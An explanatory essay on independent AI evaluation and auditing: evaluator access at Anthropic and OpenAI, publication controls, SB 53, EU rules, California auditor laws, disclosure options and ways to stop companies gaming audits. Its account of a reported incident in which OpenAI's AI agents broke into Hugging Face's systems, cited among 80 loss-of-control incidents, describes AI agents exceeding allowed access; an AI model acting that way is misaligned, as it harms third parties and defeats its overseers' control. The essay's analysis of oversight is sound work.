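In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The negotiations that followed were mainly about who would control publication. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October. Both companies disputed parts of that account. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

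Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

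OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows the main terms for which both access and publication rules are known.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
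| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests for six weeks; approved staff | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
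| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that the agreement was narrower than what METR had proposed.

Anthropic's METR arrangement is the most open of these. Anthropic compares it to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

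METR's 5 November report shows what readers get from such access, though it came from a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

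That argument is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR at least listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. It also published an awkward conclusion about a company that was preparing to sell shares and whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose of the arrangement is for the evaluator to see what the public can't and then publish a reasoned conclusion.

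OpenAI's terms drew more criticism, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter people with something to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

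Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The blogger also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They test models and monitoring, so they don't amount to the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues propose.

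An evaluator with excellent access may still need months to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers got six days on site to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than people. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves reported these limits.

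### What the law makes public or punishable

According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law took effect in January 2026. A developer must follow its published framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. This rule would have required Google DeepMind and xAI to give reasons for revisions like those they made in 2025.

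SB 53 also lets a company redact trade secrets and security details from what it discloses, but the company generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office instead of the public, and the office publishes anonymised summaries. Only the attorney general can seek fines for violations.

The European Union relies more on disclosure to regulators. Companies that sign its code of practice send their frameworks and reports on their models to the EU AI Office, and publish summaries only where doing so would help manage risks. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code apply whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion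 in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The code is less precise about audits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models without specifying what that means. A company could argue that a few days with the public version of a model is appropriate, while an evaluator might want months with a version that has no safeguards. Until regulators settle this, two companies could both report an external evaluation even though their evaluators had very different access.

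In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a registry of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for those with proven expertise. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. Their reports must describe the audit's scope and limitations, the problems found and how the company should fix them. From 2029, anyone who conducts an audit covered by the law must be registered.

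These laws make audits voluntary for AI companies, but a court can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues over harm that a model caused. That could encourage companies to hire auditors, but also to choose lenient ones. The independence rules and the registry should make lenient auditors harder to hire. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that a separate law will require operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits.

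OpenAI supported the two auditing laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Cost is a fair concern, since a company might have to pay for several similar audits. California's rules partly address this by letting auditors reuse work done for comparable standards.

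Courts have not yet shown how strictly they will apply such laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and what he called a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Those accusations cover much more than paperwork, so a ruling may not settle what counts as breaking a published framework.

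### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to make vaguer promises, but California's fine is small enough that this is less of a concern. SB 53's full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance of breaking a firm promise once, its expected fine is no more than $100,000. Its lawyers would probably worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits, which could follow a broken promise even without SB 53.

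Companies also weakened promises before SB 53 existed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released a model under the third level without publishing everything the original promise had covered. It replied that it had revised its system in 2024 and that its current policy did define when the fourth level would apply. American frameworks were still voluntary then, so fines under SB 53 can't explain the change. Competition, or finding that a promise was impractical, would be enough to explain it.

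A more recent example fits the liability explanation better. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, accuses Anthropic of creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports his claim that the compliance document contains no binding commitments about how Anthropic uses models internally. If Calvin is right, the company has a less ambitious document for regulators than for everyone else. That may be better than weakening the main policy, because the company can keep making ambitious promises without risking a fine, but readers need to know which document the law covers.

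Defence contracting shows a way to avoid the problem. MORSECORP couldn't improve its score by deleting a requirement, because the government had written all 110 of them. SB 53 requires companies to cover certain subjects but mostly lets them choose their own thresholds and responses. Legislators could set a minimum for the most important promises and penalise false statements about meeting it. Companies could still promise more, and regulators could treat honest failures to keep those extra promises more leniently than lies about them.

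Homewood and colleagues suggest a smaller change, which is to state what will trigger an action. For example, a company could name the test result that would require it to consult outside experts, instead of saying that it "may" consult them. A scorer can reward this, as SaferAI does by marking down optional wording, but the reward has to outweigh the legal risk.

### Choosing how much to disclose

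An organisation has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares five options, assuming someone independent has done the scoring.

| Option | Accountability | Gaming | Security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication of scores and evidence | Strong, because anyone can dispute a mark | Companies can write to the criteria, but outsiders can catch them | Risky for weaknesses that nobody has fixed | High, mainly for legal review and redaction |
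| A level without detail | Weak, because nobody can tell what lies behind it | Easy, through narrow scope or a generous scale | Little risk | Cheap to publish, though the appraisal may be expensive |
| Full publication after a delay | Moderate, because consequences come late | Harder if the company can't alter the record in the meantime | Good if the company fixes flaws before the deadline | Moderate, with records to keep and deadlines to enforce |
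| Disclosure to a regulator only | Strong with an active regulator, weak with a passive one | Harder if the regulator can inspect | Fewer readers, but a leak could be serious | High for the regulator, which needs expert staff |
| Pass-or-fail certification | Strong if failure blocks a sale or release | Companies do just enough to pass, or look for an easy certifier | Little risk | High, with regular renewals |

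The best option depends on the information. A company loses little by publishing all the marks and evidence for its safety framework, because the framework is already public. Publishing the details of security gaps would help attackers, so a regulator or auditor could see those details while the public sees the number of serious gaps and how long the company took to fix them.

Delaying publication works well for a fault that the company can repair, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal account details. But it works badly for judging a release decision, because AI companies often replace their models within months, and a report that appears a year later may describe a model that nobody uses. Someone other than the company should set the publication date in advance, so that the company can't keep finding reasons to wait.

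Regulators can also leak confidential information. In July 2026, American bank regulators decided to restrict how they send and store highly sensitive information from bank examinations, and to use alternatives such as reviewing it on site. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that the regulators will also notify banks within 72 hours if someone compromises the data. An AI regulator could avoid holding the most dangerous material by inspecting it at the company, though this would require extra travel and leave less time for analysis.

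Certification is useful for a buyer who only needs a yes or no. A hospital's purchasing manager may never read a 60-page report but can easily require a certificate. Certification is better for enforcing minimum standards than for encouraging improvement, because a company that has passed gains nothing by doing more. The more valuable a certificate is, the more pressure the certifier will face to grant it.

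### Remedies for gaming

Scorers can change their indicators so that companies can't prepare an answer to every question, but this makes scores from different years hard to compare, as happened with the 2025 transparency index. Scorers could instead keep some indicators fixed and write new ones on the same subjects each year. If a company scores 90% on the fixed indicators and 50% on the new ones, it may have learned the questions instead of improving. The new questions could also just be harder, so the scorer should check whether companies that have never seen either set show the same gap.

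Changing the questions helps only when the answers show something about what a company does in practice. A company with good writers can produce a policy on any subject within a week. Random checks are better at showing whether anyone follows it.

Suppose a company says it has 50 safety controls in place, but five of them exist only on paper. If an auditor tests ten controls at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 69%. Testing 20 raises it to 93%. If the company chooses which controls the auditor tests, the chance could be zero. If only one control were missing, ten random tests would find it just 20% of the time. An auditor should therefore test the most important controls every time and sample the rest.

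Since CMMI version 2.0 came out in 2018, its software appraisals have used a random process to help select the projects that appraisers examine, so a company can't simply present its best ones.

Staff can still behave unusually well when they know that reviewers are coming. Surprise checks reduce this, but they are disruptive. Homewood and colleagues suggest also holding reviews around important events, such as the release of a new model. Any extra care staff take then comes when it is most useful. Brundage and colleagues would add automated monitoring between reviews and withdraw an audit's conclusions when the facts behind them change. A company shouldn't keep displaying a certificate for safeguards that an update has removed.

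Publishing the evidence behind a score lets outsiders find mistakes and exaggerations that the scorer missed. It works best when the evidence is hard to fake, as nursing homes' payroll records were. But it can also create security risks. If MORSECORP had published its result on every requirement behind its score of -142, it would have informed its customers but also shown attackers where its network was weak. In a case like that, random checks by a cleared auditor would have been safer, and they could have exposed the false score of 104 long before the company's head of security went to court.
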